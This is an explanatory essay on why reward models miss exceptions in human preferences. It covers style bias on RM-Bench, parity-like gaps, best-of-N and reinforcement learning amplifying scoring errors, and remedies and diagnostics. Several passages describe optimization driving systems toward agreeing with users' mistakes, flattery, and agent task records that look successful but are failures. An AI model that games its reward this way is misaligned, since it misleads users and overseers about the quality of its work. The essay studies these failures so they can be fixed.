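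RM-Bench, a test of reward models, separates content from style by pairing a correct and an incorrect answer to each prompt, each written in three styles: short, long, and long with formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the correct answer is more elaborate in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the incorrect answer is more elaborate in Hard pairs. A model that judged only by elaborateness would get all the Easy pairs right, half of the Normal ones and none of the Hard ones.

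*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports that five reward models were right in 52.5 per cent of Hard pairs on average. On a second set, in which people had preferred the answer with the less favoured style, the average was 33 per cent and the lowest score was 20 per cent. Scores far below 50 per cent mean that a model is following a signal that favours the wrong answer. If a correct signal from the content offsets that one, the average can stay near 50 per cent. Models that found no signal, as with a parity, would also average about 50 per cent, so the Hard average alone does not show which of the two happened.

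### If some exceptions give no signal

If human values are as hard to learn as parity functions, a reward model learns the default and does no better than chance on some of the exceptions. In the earlier example, a default decides 98 per cent of cases and a parity of 20 out of 100 features decides the rest, so the model's accuracy is 99 per cent.

An ordinary benchmark would probably miss the problem. If each human label has an 80 per cent chance of being correct, a perfect model scores 80 per cent and the flawed one 79.4 per cent. With 3,000 test pairs, the sampling error is 0.7 points, larger than the 0.6-point difference between the models.

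More data of the same kind would hardly help. Among 100,000 judgments, about 2,000 are hard cases, so one query can test at most about 2,000 of the 5.4 × 10^20 candidate parities. A training run that makes a trillion queries has at most a 0.0004 per cent chance of getting an informative answer. With a million judgments, the limit rises only to 0.004 per cent.

In practice, some models are accurate on average but much less accurate on difficult cases. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that judge whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. They were right about 90 per cent of the time overall, but 20 to 43 percentage points less often on a set made up mostly of failures that look like successes. Some judges accepted almost every failure in this set. The best two, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, recognized about 70 per cent of the successes and 70 per cent of the failures. Some drop was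 inevitable, because the set concentrates on cases that judges tend to miss. The judges also seem to rely on a simple signal, whether the record reads like a completed task, so their errors look more like the result of a shortcut than of a goal as hard to learn as a parity function.

A model can also miss exceptions because it has too little data to justify a complex rule. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, explain this with a result from Bayesian statistics, where a learner weighs all possible solutions by how probable the data make them. With n examples, the learner prefers the solution with the lowest value of approximately

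n·ℓ + λ·ln n,

where ℓ is the average loss and λ measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a rule that includes the exceptions lowers the average loss by 0.001 but raises λ by 50. With 100,000 examples, the gain in fit is 100 and the penalty is about 576, so the learner prefers the simpler, less accurate rule. The preference reverses at about 670,000 examples. Gradient descent only roughly resembles this kind of learner, and it might never find the better rule if that rule contained a long parity. If the exceptions give it a signal, though, more data of the same kind should eventually be enough.

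### Picking the best of 100

A small share of errors in a reward model can do a lot of damage once a system searches for outputs with high scores. One common method, best-of-N, generates N candidate outputs and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose 1 per cent of candidates are bad outputs that the model ranks above all the good ones. If the model ranks everything else correctly, it orders about 98 per cent of random pairs correctly. But best-of-N selects a bad output whenever at least one of the N candidates is bad, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N.

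| Candidates | If 1% are bad outputs ranked on top | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 63% |

Shapira and colleagues prove a general formula that gives the same result. If U is the share of candidates that score no higher than a given one, best-of-N changes the frequency of any behaviour by N times its covariance with U^(N−1). For N = 100, U^99 is about 0.37 for a candidate at the 99th percentile and about 10^−30 for one in the middle, so only the behaviour of the top few candidates matters. As N grew in their experiments, agreement with users' mistakes became more common on questions where the reward model favoured it and less common on the others.

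Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In the idealized version that Shapira and colleagues analyze, training multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(βr), where r is the output's reward and β is the strength of the optimization. If β is 1 and a bad kind of output scores 5 points higher than everything else, training raises its share of outputs from 1 per cent to 60 per cent.

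An exception that doesn't affect the model's scores is less dangerous. If 1 per cent of candidates are bad and their scores are distributed like those of the other candidates, the highest-scoring of 100 is bad only 1 per cent of the time. The danger is greater if a simple feature leads the model to score a whole group of unusual cases highly. Suppose 2 per cent of candidates belong to such a group, the model ranks them all on top, and a parity function it has not learned determines which half of them are bad. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates then comes from this group 87 per cent of the time and is bad 43 per cent of the time.

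Accuracy on pairs is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a reward model selects outputs. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), retraining models that score image captions on verified outputs of the system they were meant to guide made them better at selecting captions but less accurate on the benchmark.

### What the remedies change

The right remedy depends on whether the learner lacks examples, has the wrong weights or cannot find the rule. In the table, "simple exceptions" are exceptions that correlate with something the model can already compute.

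| Remedy | What it changes | Simple exceptions | Parity-like exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs aimed at exceptions | How often the learner sees them | Often enough | Little help |
| Editing the head | The weights on existing features | Helps | No help without a feature for the parity |
| Labels for intermediate judgments | What the learner has to predict | Saves examples | Can split the parity into short steps |
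| Written criteria | What the learner knows in advance | Helps | Removes the search if people can state the rule |
| Reasoning before scoring | How many steps the model can take | Helps with subtle errors | Helps apply a known rule |

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried the first remedy. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained reward models to prefer the other answer. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent on average. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for flattery, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection.

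Their method makes this likely, because the new pairs show each feature only in worse answers. A model can learn from them that lists are bad, which is no more accurate than the rule that lists are good. To learn when a list is appropriate, it would need pairs in which the answer with a list is better and similar pairs in which it is worse.

Editing the head did better on style conflicts. For each of several features, such as length and confidence, Liu and colleagues found the direction C that varies with it and removed part of the head's weight along C. They chose an amount that kept accuracy on ordinary pairs nearly the same. Average accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench rose by 8.3 points, to 60.8 per cent, while two methods that retrained the models on altered data gained 4.2 and 2.0 points. On the second set of style conflicts, average accuracy rose by 18 points, to about 51 per cent.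 Since the features themselves did not change, at least this part of the gap came from how the head weighted them.

Labels for intermediate judgments could help more if the verdict is a parity. Suppose the verdict in the hard cases is the parity of 20 out of 100 features, and people also label ten intermediate results, each the parity of two of those 20. The learner then has to test only 4,950 pairs of features for each result, and 1,024 subsets of the ten results for the verdict. This applies Daniely's argument about teachers to preference data.

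Existing labels are not chosen this way. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) discusses reward models that learn separate ratings for correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then add them up with fixed weights. These models tend to do worse than others on the Easy and Normal pairs of RM-Bench, and the paper attributes this to noise from the complexity and verbosity ratings. A weighted sum also cannot express an exception that reverses a verdict unless one of the ratings already includes that exception.

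Developers can also give a model its goals in words instead of examples. A written rule can name all 20 features at once, so nobody has to search 5.4 × 10^20 candidates. Wojtowicz and colleagues combined words with examples. After each choice, their system showed people what it had inferred, such as a liking for privacy, and let them correct it. The corrections further improved its predictions of new choices. These corrections adjust the weights on dimensions the system has already found, so they would not add an exception that nobody had named. Written criteria have the same limit, since people often recognize an exception only when they meet it.

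Some recent reward models write out their reasoning before they give a score. *Think Twice* (2025) describes one that examines an answer in two turns to reduce the chance of missing a small factual slip or a weak logical step. Reasoning lets a model check many conditions one at a time, which Hahn and Rofin's results suggest would help with a long parity. But if developers train the reasoning only on whether the final score matches people's choices, the model gets no signal about which conditions to check. Reasoning therefore seems most useful when combined with written criteria or labelled steps.

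### Telling the explanations apart

When a reward model does badly on a group of cases, developers can ask the same people to judge those cases again, ask other people to judge them, and train the model on more cases from that group.

| Explanation | People's judgments | The model's accuracy | With more pairs from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | People often contradict themselves | Limited by their consistency | Levels off at that limit |
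| Disagreement | People repeat their own verdicts but differ from each other | Limited by the size of the majority | Improves if the model knows who is judging |
| Shortcut | People agree | Can be far below 50% | Rises quickly |
| Missing data | People agree | Anywhere from chance upwards | Rises steadily |
| Parity-like gap | People agree | About 50% | Stays there until the model gets intermediate judgments |

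For example, developers could collect 10,000 pairs from the difficult group on which people clearly agree. The typical sampling error of a correlation is then 0.01, so a learner could detect any feature whose correlation with people's choices is 0.05 or more. If the model's accuracy on new pairs stayed at 50 per cent, even with all its weights free to change, no feature it could easily compute would have a correlation that large. The developers could then add people's answers to simpler questions, such as whether the act defeats the purpose of the rule. If accuracy rose sharply with the same 10,000 pairs, the model had lacked an intermediate step. This would not prove that the step is a parity, because a network can also lack a feature that is complicated in some other way.

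Anyone testing a reward model should first check that the test measures what they think it does. Ghazaryan and Dönmez initially found that one of their reward models, with 70 billion parameters, correctly picked the more pleasant of two situations only 42 per cent of the time. The test had presented each situation as the answer to a yes-or-no question. When the prompt instead asked for a description of a pleasant situation, the model was right 69 per cent of the time.

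The effect was larger for short statements about everyday morality, in which a small change makes an act acceptable or unacceptable. The same model went from 39 to 99.6 per cent on properly matched pairs, and all five models reached at least 95.9 per cent. The apparent gap here came from the wording of the prompt. These pairs resemble those Schramowski and colleagues used to test BERT, and are where one would expect a parity-like exception to cause trouble.

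One gap remained with either wording. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that, for long accounts of personal conflicts from Reddit, the models scored a randomly chosen acceptable act above an unacceptable one between 55 and 66 per cent of the time. They consider these cases genuinely hard. The accounts are unrelated stories, so differences in topic and style may hide whatever signal the models have. Researchers could test this by changing one detail of an account at a time and asking both people and models to compare the two versions.

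Oprea and Bâra (2026) report results in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that might seem to suggest parities. They trained ten language models on a public set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. All ten scored below 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score rose to 0.84 when they added four measurements to the text: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it was a refusal and how closely it related to the prompt. Each measurement had only a weak effect on its own, but their interactions mattered.

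A staircase function would produce this pattern too, whereas in a parity no single feature would have an effect on its own. With four yes-or-no features, there are only 16 possible parities, so a learner could easily find any of them. The improvement from such basic measurements also suggests that the original models failed to extract information plainly present in the text, which points to limits in their training rather than to preferences that give no signal.
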